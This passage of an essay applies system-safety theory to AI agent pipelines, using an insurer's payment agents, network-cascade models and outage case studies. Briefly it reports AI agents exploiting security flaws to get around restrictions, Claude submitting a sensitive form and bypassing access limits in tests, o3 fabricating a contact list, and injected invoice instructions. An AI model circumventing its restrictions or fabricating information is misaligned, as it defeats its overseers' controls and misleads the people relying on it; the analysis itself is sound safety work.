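The designers do not have to predict why someone will open the door. The switch cuts the power whether a technician is tired, misreads a label or follows a faulty manual, so it rules out a whole class of accidents. Dulac and colleagues make the related point that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing everything that might sink the ship. Lifeboats reduce deaths from almost any cause of sinking, although they do not prevent the sinking itself.

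This is a strong reply to Perrow, because a system usually has far fewer hazards than ways of reaching them. But someone still has to think of the hazard, the switch has to work, and the electricity must have no other route to the technician.

### A payment agent, step by step

Suppose the insurer applies the method to its claims chain. The amounts and deadlines below are only illustrations.

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint | Control |
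|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays money that it does not owe and cannot recover | The payment agent can send any number of instant transfers | Transfers stay below $20,000 a day unless a person allows more | A separate payment service holds the bank password and counts the total |
| An honest customer goes unpaid | An agent can reject or hold a claim without anyone noticing | A person reviews every rejected or held claim within two days | Such claims go to a clerk, and a manager gets an alert if one is late |
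| A thief receives a customer's money | An agent can change a customer's bank details and then pay | No payment goes to a new account until the customer confirms it | The payment service blocks the account and contacts the customer |

If the average claim is $200, the daily limit allows at most about 100 wrong payments, whether the cause is a misread date, a bad model update or an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. The review of rejected and held claims also lets the insurer identify honest customers affected by the unexpected link between misdated invoices and fraud scores, even if it has not discovered that link.

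The limit may fail if it is only an instruction to the payment agent, because the agent may misread it or a fraudster may talk the agent out of it. It also fails if the agent can send money another way, such as through a refund tool, or if the service counts each agent's payments separately, in which case ten agents could send $200,000 a day. Leveson and colleagues warn that accidents are especially likely where two controllers control the same process, because each may think the other is acting. For example, the clerk and the fraud agent may each assume that the other has checked the date.

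The limit also delays valid claims. If a storm produces 300 valid claims of $200 in a day, 100 must wait until the next day and another 100 until the day after, unless someone raises the limit. A manager who raises it after every storm may eventually leave it too high to matter. Leveson and colleagues expect this drift towards danger in most organisations, so they want designers to study the pressures on each control as well as the control itself.

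### System safety for AI developers

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have neglected these lessons. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two groups.) Developers tend to treat good benchmark results, alignment training and output filters as evidence of safety, but these mostly concern one component. Kroll and colleagues consider them necessary but insufficient, because harm depends on how people and organisations use the model.

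One of their examples is a model that US healthcare providers used for choosing patients to receive extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. Black patients spent less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model that predicted costs more accurately would have had the same problem.

Much of Kroll and colleagues' advice is about power within companies. Simply appointing a critic achieves little, since in experiments an official devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues saw the role as a formality. Kroll and colleagues are more positive about the "error budget" that large technology companies use to keep their services running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that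 time, the company delays new features. They think this works because managers commit to the rule before they are under pressure to launch something. They also warn that it depends on the company's own interest in avoiding outages, and that regulators may have to step in where safety conflicts with profit.

Kroll and colleagues write that good practice can reduce risk but never "solve" it, which is closer to Perrow's position than much of the dispute suggests.

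The evidence that system safety reduces accidents is also weaker than the argument for it. Leveson and colleagues list several projects in which they used their version of the method, including studies of the Space Shuttle programme and outpatient surgery. In a model of NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work led to more rework. An early emphasis on safety improved the schedule and the budget. But these results come from a simulation and do not show that organisations using the method have fewer accidents than others.

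Of the programmes Leveson and colleagues describe, SUBSAFE, which protects US Navy submarines from flooding, has the best record. By their count, no submarine had been lost through a hull failure in the programme's 45 years. Kroll and colleagues, however, count one loss among the submarines it covered, the Scorpion, which sank after the Navy cut safety work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner. Choosing priorities is unusually easy for SUBSAFE, since a flooded submarine is useless for any mission. Leveson and colleagues therefore doubt that a company with competitors and deadlines could simply copy it.

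### Proof that software meets its specification

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, provided certain assumptions hold.

The insurer's daily limit is a simple example of how this works. Let T be the total that the payment service has sent today, p the next payment, and C the limit of $20,000. The service sends the payment only if T + p ≤ C, and then adds p to T. T starts at zero each midnight and rises only when the new total has passed this check, so it can never exceed C, however many requests the agents send and whatever the requests contain.

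The proof is correct, but it assumes that only one copy of the service is running. Suppose the insurer adds a second copy to handle more claims. If both copies read a total of $19,900 at the same moment and each approves a $100 payment, the insurer will have sent $20,100. With a hundred copies, it could exceed the limit by almost $10,000.

Real verified systems have had problems of this kind. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report finding 16 bugs in three verified programs that run across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. They came from false assumptions, mostly about the places where verified code met unverified code. Hardware can break assumptions too. Kroll and colleagues mention a Space Shuttle mission on which a crack made one electronic component behave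 like another, so the control modules disagreed about the sensor readings.

A specification can also be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software would have passed a proof of correctness because it did what its specification required. Dulac and colleagues write that most software-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

AI models can now write very long proofs that a computer checks step by step, which should make verification practical for much more software. The checker protects against errors in the proof, so it matters little whether a person or a model wrote it. But it cannot check whether the specification expresses what people want. For example, a service that never pays anyone would satisfy the insurer's daily limit. If the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof, one misunderstanding may affect all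 three, so a person still needs to read the specification.

A proof about code also does not show how a language model will behave. Engineers could prove that the software running the intake agent does its arithmetic correctly, or that the agent always returns a valid date. But 3 April is a valid date even if the shop meant 4 March. To prove that the agent reads 04/03 correctly, they would need a formal definition of what every possible invoice means, including which country's date format the shop used, and nobody has one.

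Verification is therefore more useful for the controls around a model than for the model's judgement. Even for those controls, a proof covers only what engineers have specified. The OpenAI agents in Hochstein's example used previously unknown security flaws to get around restrictions. A proof about the payment service would not rule out such a flaw in the computer that stores the bank password.

### Is air traffic control tightly coupled?

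Perrow, the high reliability researchers and Leveson's group disagree partly because they classify the same systems differently. Leveson and colleagues argue that if Perrow were right, the systems he called complex and tightly coupled would have the worst safety records. Yet nuclear weapons have never detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which Perrow placed lower on his chart, has always been dangerous. This test is not quite fair, because Perrow's theory is about system accidents, which he thought were rare, and most deaths in mines could come from ordinary component failures.

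Their objection to his categories is stronger. Perrow gave each industry one place on the chart, but engineers can design very different systems for the same purpose. He classed space missions as tightly coupled, for instance, although spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. His critics suggest that he was misled by US nuclear power, where the government had required one basic design. If so, people can learn little about coupling from a label such as "nuclear plant" or "AI agent", and have to examine the particular design.

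Leveson and colleagues make the same complaint about the high reliability researchers, who treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that good organisation had made safe. Leveson's group argues that it is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, set strict rules for handing an aircraft from one controller to the next, and reserved different airspace for different kinds of flight. The spacing between aircraft also gives controllers time to correct a mistake. If one aircraft is five miles behind another and flying 60 miles an hour faster, a controller has five minutes before it catches up.

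The high reliability researchers' own evidence supports this. Rochlin and colleagues note that civil air traffic controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" and use fixed, cautious rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart.

Aircraft carriers are harder to classify. Leveson and colleagues point out that the researchers visited them in peacetime, when a carrier could delay or divert aircraft in bad weather. A junior sailor can safely stop a landing because there is little other traffic nearby. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Likewise, the insurer can safely let a clerk stop payments if the claims can wait, but perhaps not let the clerk change how the agents work.

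Even so, a crowded flight deck has much less slack than a continent's airspace. Rochlin and colleagues considered carriers the most extreme of their three cases because conditions there were the least stable. Leveson's group replies that carrier technology has changed slowly over 75 years. Both descriptions can be true, since the crew changes much faster than the equipment. Dulac and colleagues also question whether carriers are especially safe, because landing on one has a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

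They also object to the definition of high reliability. Roberts had proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. They argue that if something could go wrong every second, an organisation would have 80,000 chances of disaster in a day, so it could have a disaster every day and still qualify. In her later history, Roberts answers critics of the definition with a list of criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993. Among other things, the organisation must perform well as well as safely, cannot easily trade safety for output, and cannot rely on trial and error because its first error could be catastrophic. These criteria are clearer, but they describe the demands on an organisation and not the coupling of its system, so air traffic control could meet all of them and still be loosely coupled.

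The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, which Roberts includes among the original cases, might be a better counterexample to Perrow, because nuclear plants were his model of a complex, tightly coupled system. But a good record at a single plant covers too few years to show whether he was wrong.

According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow replied that normal accidents remain inevitable even if an organisation follows high reliability practices. The practices could still make such accidents much rarer.

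Leveson's argument therefore supports engineering in the broad sense but weakens the case for it in the narrow sense. If air traffic control is safe because aircraft are kept far apart, its record does not show that better controllers or equipment could make a tightly coupled system safe. Leveson and colleagues also rank redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. For the insurer, this favours the daily limit and the review of rejected claims over a second fraud agent running on the same model.

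They admit that loosely coupled designs may be too inefficient to do the job acceptably. Air traffic control itself had stayed much the same for 30 years, partly because nobody had managed to introduce new technology safely, and attempts to fit more aircraft into the sky had stalled.

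## The view that coupling should be loosened so that failures stay small

Leveson's group and Perrow disagree about whether system accidents are inevitable, but both recommend looser coupling. Several writers on AI have adopted this recommendation. They expect faults to keep occurring and want designers to limit how far and how fast each one can spread.

### The argument

The harm from faults depends on how often they occur and how much damage each one does. Suppose a fault makes the insurer's agents misread dates ten times a year, and each time they wrongly pay 1,000 claims of $200 before anyone notices. The insurer loses $2 million a year. If better models and tests halve the number of faults, the loss falls to $1 million. If the insurer instead pays claims in batches of 100, and a clerk catches each fault before the next batch goes out, the loss falls to $200,000, even though the agents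 are no more accurate.

Like the daily payment limit, a small batch limits the damage even from faults that nobody has thought of, because designers can choose its size without predicting which faults will occur.

Testing does miss faults. In an essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. If a tool only raises alerts, doctors can still treat the patients it misses.

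Loosening a tightly coupled system makes obvious sense if, as Perrow claims, the system is bound to have a large accident. It also makes sense if engineers can find every serious fault, because the system has to run while they look, and small failures help them find the faults. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The markets survived, so regulators could learn from the crash and introduce new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

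The argument depends on damage growing as a fault spreads. That happens with wrong payments, but some single actions are disastrous by themselves. Paying in batches would not help if an agent's first mistake was to publish every customer's bank details.

### Who holds this view

Maas combines the argument with Perrow's pessimism, and holds that nobody can design out the risk of cascading errors without giving up many of AI's benefits. Maas suggests reducing either the coupling or the opacity of AI systems wherever possible, and hopes that a variety of AI architectures would insulate networks from flash crashes.

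Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik also build on Perrow in *Meltdown* (2018), a popular book about failures in business and technology. They recommend simpler, more transparent systems with more slack. They accept that this is not always practical, and spend much of the book on better ways to make decisions and hear dissent.

Bianchi and colleagues suggested a more specific measure, a confirmation screen. They imagined a self-driving car that communicates through a language model, which would need access to the brakes and steering. The screen would display "Would you like to perform operation X?" so that a person could stop a misunderstanding before the car acted on it. This would suit a change of destination but not an emergency stop, because the driver would have no time to read the question. The consultancy Thoughtworks also warns, in *Human-in-the-loop theater*, that a person's approval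 can become a formality. Maas adds that the person may end up mainly taking the blame.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic than Maas. They expect AI to remain a tool that people control, and recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, is a broader aim than loose coupling, because a tightly coupled system can be resilient if its operators have good backups and can restore it quickly.

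Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present the most detailed design in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, could first emerge from many specialised agents that trade and delegate work to one another. They would confine such agents to bounded economies, which are markets separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would obtain outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would verify outputs such as payments before they took effect. Barriers would also divide the market internally. For example, an agent that runs code could call an agent that reads databases only through a slow, monitored gateway.

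One argument for looser coupling also applies to ordinary companies. Developers cannot easily inspect how a model reaches a decision, but they can observe and restrict the messages and payments between agents. A system of many agents may therefore be easier to govern than a single model with the same abilities.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge what they call the leakage problem. A market of agents is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and every channel that allows this can also let a failure out. If the insurer's agents could not cause any payment, a misread date would cost nothing, but no customer would be paid. Tomašev and colleagues propose a compromise in which designers define, monitor and control every channel, but they admit that agents might produce more requests than people can verify. Their proposal is for a future network of agents, and they want developers to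 test different designs on narrow uses first.

### What designers can loosen

Designers can change how many links connect the parts of a system, how strong or fast those links are, how alike the parts are, and whether anyone can undo an action. The insurer can make changes of each kind.

Removing a link stops faults from travelling along it. The insurer could restrict the fraud agent to records a clerk has confirmed, so that misread dates don't affect other customers' fraud scores. Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar principle to agent markets, where each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, that determines which tools and data it can use. The insurer's fraud agent would see new claims later, though, and might miss a fraud that began that week.

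A weaker link still carries a fault, but with less effect. For example, the coverage agent would depend less on the intake agent's record if it also received the invoice. The fraud agent could respond to an unusual number of claims on one day by flagging them for a closer look instead of rejecting them. The misdated storm claims would then take up some of the clerk's time, but honest customers would still get their money.

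The insurer could slow the chain down by bringing back the overnight queue. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limits on how often agents can send requests and a tiny charge for each interaction, modelled on financial transaction taxes. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for faults.

The insurer could make the parts less alike by running the fraud agent on another developer's model or by updating the four agents on different days. But Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one base model are less likely to have conflicting aims. The insurer wants agents that share its aims but make different mistakes, and changing an agent's model can affect both its aims and its mistakes.

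Finally, the insurer could keep the option to cancel payments until the evening. Where nobody can undo an action, compensation is a partial substitute. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. An injured party could receive the bond if an overseer found the agent negligent. The bond could make up for a lost payment, but it couldn't make leaked bank details private again.

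### Cascades between networks

Network theory offers some support for the idea that loosening can change the way a system fails, from a sudden collapse to a gradual decline. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that need each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. In their model, a failure spreads in four steps:

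1. Some nodes in network A fail at random.
2. The gaps break A into pieces, and only nodes in the largest piece keep working.
3. Nodes in network B that depend on failed nodes in A also fail, which breaks B into pieces.
4. Nodes in A that depend on failed nodes in B fail too, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

The result depends on how many nodes in each network rely on nodes in the other. The figures below come from the model's equations for large random networks in which each node has three links on average and every node in B depends on a node in A.

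| Share of A that depends on B | Initial loss in A that destroys B | Working share of B just before | Working share of A at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 42% | Drops from 42% to zero |
| 50% | 29% | 23% | Drops from 35% to about 5% |
| 10% | 44% | Almost zero, after a gradual decline | 30%, with no sudden drop |

In this case, failure becomes gradual instead of sudden when the share of A that depends on B falls below about 21%. All of B still depends on A, so designers could avoid a sudden collapse by loosening the dependence in only one direction. Parshani and colleagues stress that failures still cascade back and forth below this threshold.

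Some networks have no such threshold. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines two grids in which each node connects only to its neighbours. Even slight dependence between the grids makes the collapse sudden. Weaker dependence still helps, because fully dependent grids collapse after losing about 17% of their nodes, while a grid with no dependence lasts until it has lost about 41%.

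Some links do more than transmit failures. Real networks often combine links through which one network depends on another with links through which they complement each other (*Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks*, 2011). Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht studied how networks share load in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011). In their model, a node with more load than it can hold sheds the load to its neighbours, which may then overflow too.

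A few links between two networks can reduce large cascades, because each network can pass some of its excess to the other. Too many links give overloads new routes and add capacity that feeds even larger cascades. The best number of links is therefore in between, and it depends on which cascades the designers most want to avoid, because suppressing cascades of one size makes those of other sizes more common.

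Suppose the insurer has two offices, each of which can review 100 claims a day. An overloaded office starts approving everything by reflex. A storm brings 150 claims to one office while the other has 40. If the offices don't share work, 150 claims get a careless review. If they split the work evenly, each can review its 95 claims properly. But if the storm brought 250 claims to the first office, an even split would give each office 145, and all 290 claims would get a careless review. A rule that an office can pass on at most 50 claims a day works better across the two storms. Both offices cope with the smaller storm, and in the larger one the second office still reviews its 90 claims properly.

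The theory fits AI agents only loosely. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks*, a 2010 paper on the same kind of load model, calls such models "toy models" that do not fully capture the workings of electrical grids. The results also concern large networks, so they are more relevant to thousands of agents across many companies than to four agents in a row. In Parshani and colleagues' model, nodes either work or fail, the first failures are random, and nobody repairs anything during the cascade. An outage at a model provider similarly stops agents that need the model, but it affects all of them at once instead of a random few.

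The model fits errors less well than outages. An agent that misreads a date keeps working and passes the wrong date on. How far the error spreads depends on whether later agents correct or repeat it. The model is still a reason to be cautious about a clean record, because a system whose parts depend strongly on each other can absorb a series of small losses and then collapse after a slightly larger one.

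### When splitting a system hides its coupling

Many software companies have tried to loosen the coupling in their systems by dividing large programs into microservices, small programs that separate teams can change and run independently. Several writers, including Nalagath (2026) in *Why AI Agents Are Repeating 2019's Microservices Mistake*, compare this experience with the use of AI agents. An opinion piece excerpted in OODA Loop's *Multi-agent AI is the new microservices* criticizes companies for breaking workable applications into "a confusing cloud of services" and then needing extra tools and teams to manage it. InfoQ's *From Microservices to Agents* notes that microservices divide up functions, while agents divide up decisions, which brings new problems of monitoring and reliability.

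These comparisons suggest a serious objection to decoupling. A divided system may look loosely coupled while its parts still depend on one another in ways that are harder to see. Luca Mezzalira, writing about a conversation between the software architects Neal Ford and Sam Newman, explains that a team can design five well-separated services and still have a disaster because of the workflow that connects them. In an earlier generation of such systems, the complexity moved into the connecting software, which nobody owned or tested.

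In the insurer's case, the payment service might send a customer $200, but its confirmation gets lost. The claims service then treats the payment as failed and requests it again, so the customer receives $400 even though neither service has broken down. If the insurer later cancels the claim, it has to recover the money, correct the claims history and recalculate the fraud scores. If this process fails halfway through, the records will conflict. In a single program with one database, the insurer could at least make all the changes to its records succeed or fail together.

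The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of services. Nygard (2026), in *AI versus microservices*, describes a typical start-up from the 2010s that now has six thousand services and where "nobody knows how it all works". Six thousand services form about 18 million possible pairs, though most pairs never interact. Nygard adds that the number of services rarely falls, because no team eliminates its own jobs by shutting down its service.

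Williams and Yampolskiy argue, in Perrow's terms, that decentralising a system reduces its coupling but increases its complexity, and that centralising it does the opposite. If that were always true, loosening the coupling would replace one source of accidents with another. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal is open to this criticism because some of its 27 mechanisms, which are arranged in four layers, need safeguards of their own. For example, AI judges would decide whether agents had fulfilled their contracts, and designers would have to protect the judges from manipulation. Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated, which may be hard to achieve when many agents and judges share a base model.

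The best reply is that dividing a system does not by itself decouple it. Suppose each of five services works 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent. If every claim needs all five to respond at once, the chain works only about 99.5% of the time, so it is down about five times as long as a single service. If each service can instead leave its work in a queue for the next, the services are loosely coupled, and a short failure delays some claims while the other services carry on.

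Mezzalira draws a similar lesson from microservices, which worked when companies combined real decoupling with explicit contracts between services and clear responsibility for running them. At the insurer, someone responsible for the whole workflow could make a lost confirmation harmless by requiring every payment request to include the claim number and having the payment service refuse to pay the same claim twice.

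Loosening the coupling can also mean using fewer parts. The insurer could merge the intake and coverage agents into one agent that reads the invoice and the policy together, and keep the overnight queue before payment. This would remove a handoff and still give the clerk time to step in, making the system both simpler and more loosely coupled. Williams and Yampolskiy's trade-off is therefore common but not universal.

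Merging agents also has a drawback. Bianchi and colleagues point out that older machine translation systems worked in separate steps, with checks that could catch an error before it reached the next step. Modern systems do the whole job in one model, without those checks. Dividing work between two agents is thus most useful where someone can check what passes between them. The clerk can easily compare a date in a record with the date on an invoice, but would learn little from a vague prose summary.

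The insurer can look for hidden coupling by switching off one agent at a quiet time and seeing what else stops. This would show which parts need the agent running, but not what happens when it runs but makes mistakes. To find that out, the insurer would have to put deliberately misdated claims through a test copy of the chain and trace every decision they affect.

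## Whether serious failures come from unforeseen interactions or from known faults

Running deliberately misdated claims through a test copy of the insurer's chain would reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for, so the value of such testing depends on where serious failures come from. Better engineering in the narrow sense could still prevent many of them if most come from known kinds of fault. It could prevent fewer if most come from combinations that nobody foresaw, and the case for loosening the coupling would then be stronger.

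A single failure can involve both a known fault and an unforeseen interaction, since a familiar mistake can spread along a path that nobody had considered. For each case, it helps to ask whether someone had already found the fault or an ordinary test would have revealed it, whether the harm depended on an unforeseen interaction, and whether tight coupling increased the damage.

### Crashes in data-storage software

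Some of the clearest evidence that known faults cause serious failures comes from software that runs across many computers. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data. In 48 of these failures, all or most users lost data or could not use the system normally, even though engineers had designed the programs to keep running when individual machines broke down.

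In 44 of the 48 cases (92%), the program detected an error that did not have to be serious, but its error-handling code was wrong. A simple test or careful review of that code would have caught the mistake in 28 of the 48 cases (58%). Some of the error handlers only recorded the error. One contained only a log message and a "TODO" comment, and the eventual failure stopped a cluster of 4,000 machines.

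The events that led to the failures were more complicated, and 77% of the 198 failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order. In one case, a server opened part of a database and then failed, a second server opened the same part, and the conflict produced a rare error. The error handler then shut down the whole cluster. Few testers would have thought of that sequence, but any test that triggered the error would have revealed the shutdown. As with the switch in the door of the high-voltage cabinet, engineers did not need to predict what would go wrong first.

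The other 16 cases of bad error handling were harder to prevent. One came close to what Perrow meant by a system accident. A computer with faulty memory wrongly reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The controlling machine accepted the reports without checking them and marked every copy of those blocks as lost, so other users could not reach data that was intact. Keeping several copies did not help, because one faulty computer could cause them all to be marked as lost.

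Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the less serious failures. Together, these figures imply that about half of the failures with bad error handling were catastrophic, compared with about 3% of the others. Error handlers are safeguards, so the results partly support Perrow's warning that safeguards can fail. But most of the bad handlers took little effort to find, which counts against his pessimism.

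Because the study includes only 48 catastrophic failures, the true share of easily preventable ones could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. Yuan and colleagues also note that their sample excludes all errors the software handled correctly.

The findings may not transfer well to AI agents. An error handler runs only if the software detects an error, but an agent that misreads a date reports no error. Of the 44 sampled failures that produced an incorrect result, only one was catastrophic, so the study contains little evidence about silent errors of this kind.

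### Military accidents

Known faults can also persist because nobody acts on them. During the Gulf War, a Patriot missile-defence system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The system tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), specialists knew about the problem and had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

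Ding argues that Perrow's theory and high reliability theory both pay too little attention to what happens before a system enters service, and puts more weight on how the US military buys software. Contractors usually work through a fixed sequence of specification, design, coding and testing, and users try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. The study applies this explanation to three accidents and one success.

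In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display had no indicator for the rate of climb or descent, so the crew had to compare successive readings themselves. A systems engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.

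One reconstruction of the accident fits Perrow's theory better. The computer may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, so the crew asked about one aircraft and got data on another. Ding replies that the designers should have included an alert for such changes.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. In a third incident, an American pilot destroyed a battery after its radar locked on to the pilot's plane. Training exercises had already revealed that the system was poor at identifying friendly aircraft, but nobody had fixed it. The American aircraft, however, was shot down because Patriot radars close to one another had produced false missile tracks, a problem that Ding accepts developers would have struggled to discover.

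In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let several stations take control of the ship, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Crews had regularly disabled the system's touch screens to avoid accidental turns. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system.

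The successful case was the software that planned flights out of Kabul in 2021. It struggled as the number of flights grew, but its engineers were in close contact with its users and made several repairs within 12 hours.

Ding chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories, which makes the test harder to pass. But all the cases come from one country's forces, and the successful operation lasted only 17 days. The accidents also show how a known fault and tight coupling can combine to cause a failure. The Patriot crew that shot down the British aircraft had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Both better identification and more time would have helped.

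### The British air traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the computer system that prepares plans for British air traffic controllers. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), this happened in five steps:

1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system then added extra waypoints, which are the named positions that mark a route.
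2. The British system looked for the waypoint where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The aircraft now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The system stopped, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.
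5. The backup system took over, received the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The two systems had a common-cause failure because they ran the same software, even though they were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies. The backup could replace broken hardware, but it did not protect against a plan that the software could not process.

Restarting the system didn't help. The system never confirmed that it had finished processing the plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. NATS, which runs the service, had experts on both the queue and the planning system, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, knew more about how the two worked together. NATS took more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, which estimated that it then found the solution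 within 30 minutes.

In the meantime, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with around 800 in a normal busy period. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data and could restrict departures. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, so the air traffic was loosely coupled enough to remain safe. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

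NATS and the manufacturer argued that nobody could reasonably have identified this combination in advance. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering it. However, the industry knew that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide have duplicate codes, and NATS had specified that the software must handle them. The manufacturer missed this requirement when it wrote the software, and testing did not reveal the omission.

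In June 2024, NATS found that the original software from 2018 had included a partial fix, a separate check that would have sent the plan to a person and continued processing the others. The manufacturer left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

The starting fault was therefore preventable, but looser coupling would have limited the damage even if nobody had found it. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel concluded that the system should have been able to set aside a plan it could not process. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, so stopping was the safest response. The insurer would face the same choice if an invoice crashed its intake agent. It could set the invoice aside and continue, but the same problem might already have damaged other records.

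### The Amazon outage of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services depend. One program regularly wrote plans for directing traffic to the database. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations for resilience, put those plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* gives this sequence:

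1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The first copy finally applied its own plan, which was now out of date, and so replaced the newer one.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because of its age. The database's main address now led nowhere, and none of the three copies could repair it.

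This is a race condition, the same kind of fault that could let two copies of the insurer's payment service exceed the daily limit. Programmers have known about race conditions for decades and can often prevent them by making the check and the change a single step. But AWS described this particular defect as latent, meaning that it had been there unnoticed, and it took unlucky timing to trigger it.

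Engineers restored the database's addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage went on for almost 12 more hours because the failure had spread. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, which are temporary records that it must keep renewing. Renewal depended on the database, so leases expired while it was unavailable. When the database came back, the management system had so many leases to restore that they timed out before it could finish, which added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually recovered by limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines.

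Next, because of a backlog of network settings, new servers went into use before they could communicate properly. Automatic health checks failed even where the equipment was sound, so the system removed working capacity. Engineers had to switch off part of this safeguard to get the capacity back.

AWS had reason to expect that a database failure would spread to some other services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure, in September 2015, that also affected services relying on the database. But AWS could know that services depended on the database without knowing that they would struggle to recover after it returned.

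After the 2025 outage, AWS promised to fix the race condition and test how the lease system recovers, which is engineering in the narrow sense. It also planned to loosen the coupling by limiting how much capacity failed health checks can remove and by slowing incoming work when a queue grows.

### Two AI cases

In the AI Village, o3 invented a contact list that four agents then spent days looking for. The failure began with a familiar fault: language models are prone to fabricating answers, as Reid and colleagues note. It was less predictable that an empty file would seem to confirm the list's existence. A rule that agents must check a file's contents before relying on it might have stopped the search early.

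The agents in this case were coupled through their shared files. People had days to correct the agents, so speed was not the problem, but the extra time did not help because the agents kept searching.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mostly look simpler. During tests and internal use, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on its access to data and web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. None of these actions obviously required a chain of agents or a hidden interaction. The model could cause trouble outside the company because it had a direct link to real websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic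 has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes the link without changing the model.

Such cases also divide responsibility for repairs, since Anthropic can restrict Claude but only the server's owner can fix the server. Reid and colleagues expect divided responsibility to become more common as agents from different organisations interact, because some failures will fall outside any one organisation's controls.

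| Failure | Was the fault known or easy to test for? | What was hard to foresee? | How did coupling add to the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British air traffic, 2023 | Yes, NATS had specified how to treat duplicate codes | The exact route, and the plan's return after every restart | One plan blocked all the others |
| AWS, 2025 | The kind of fault was known, but apparently not this instance | The timing of the deletion and the collapse of the lease system | Other services failed with the database and recovered slowly |
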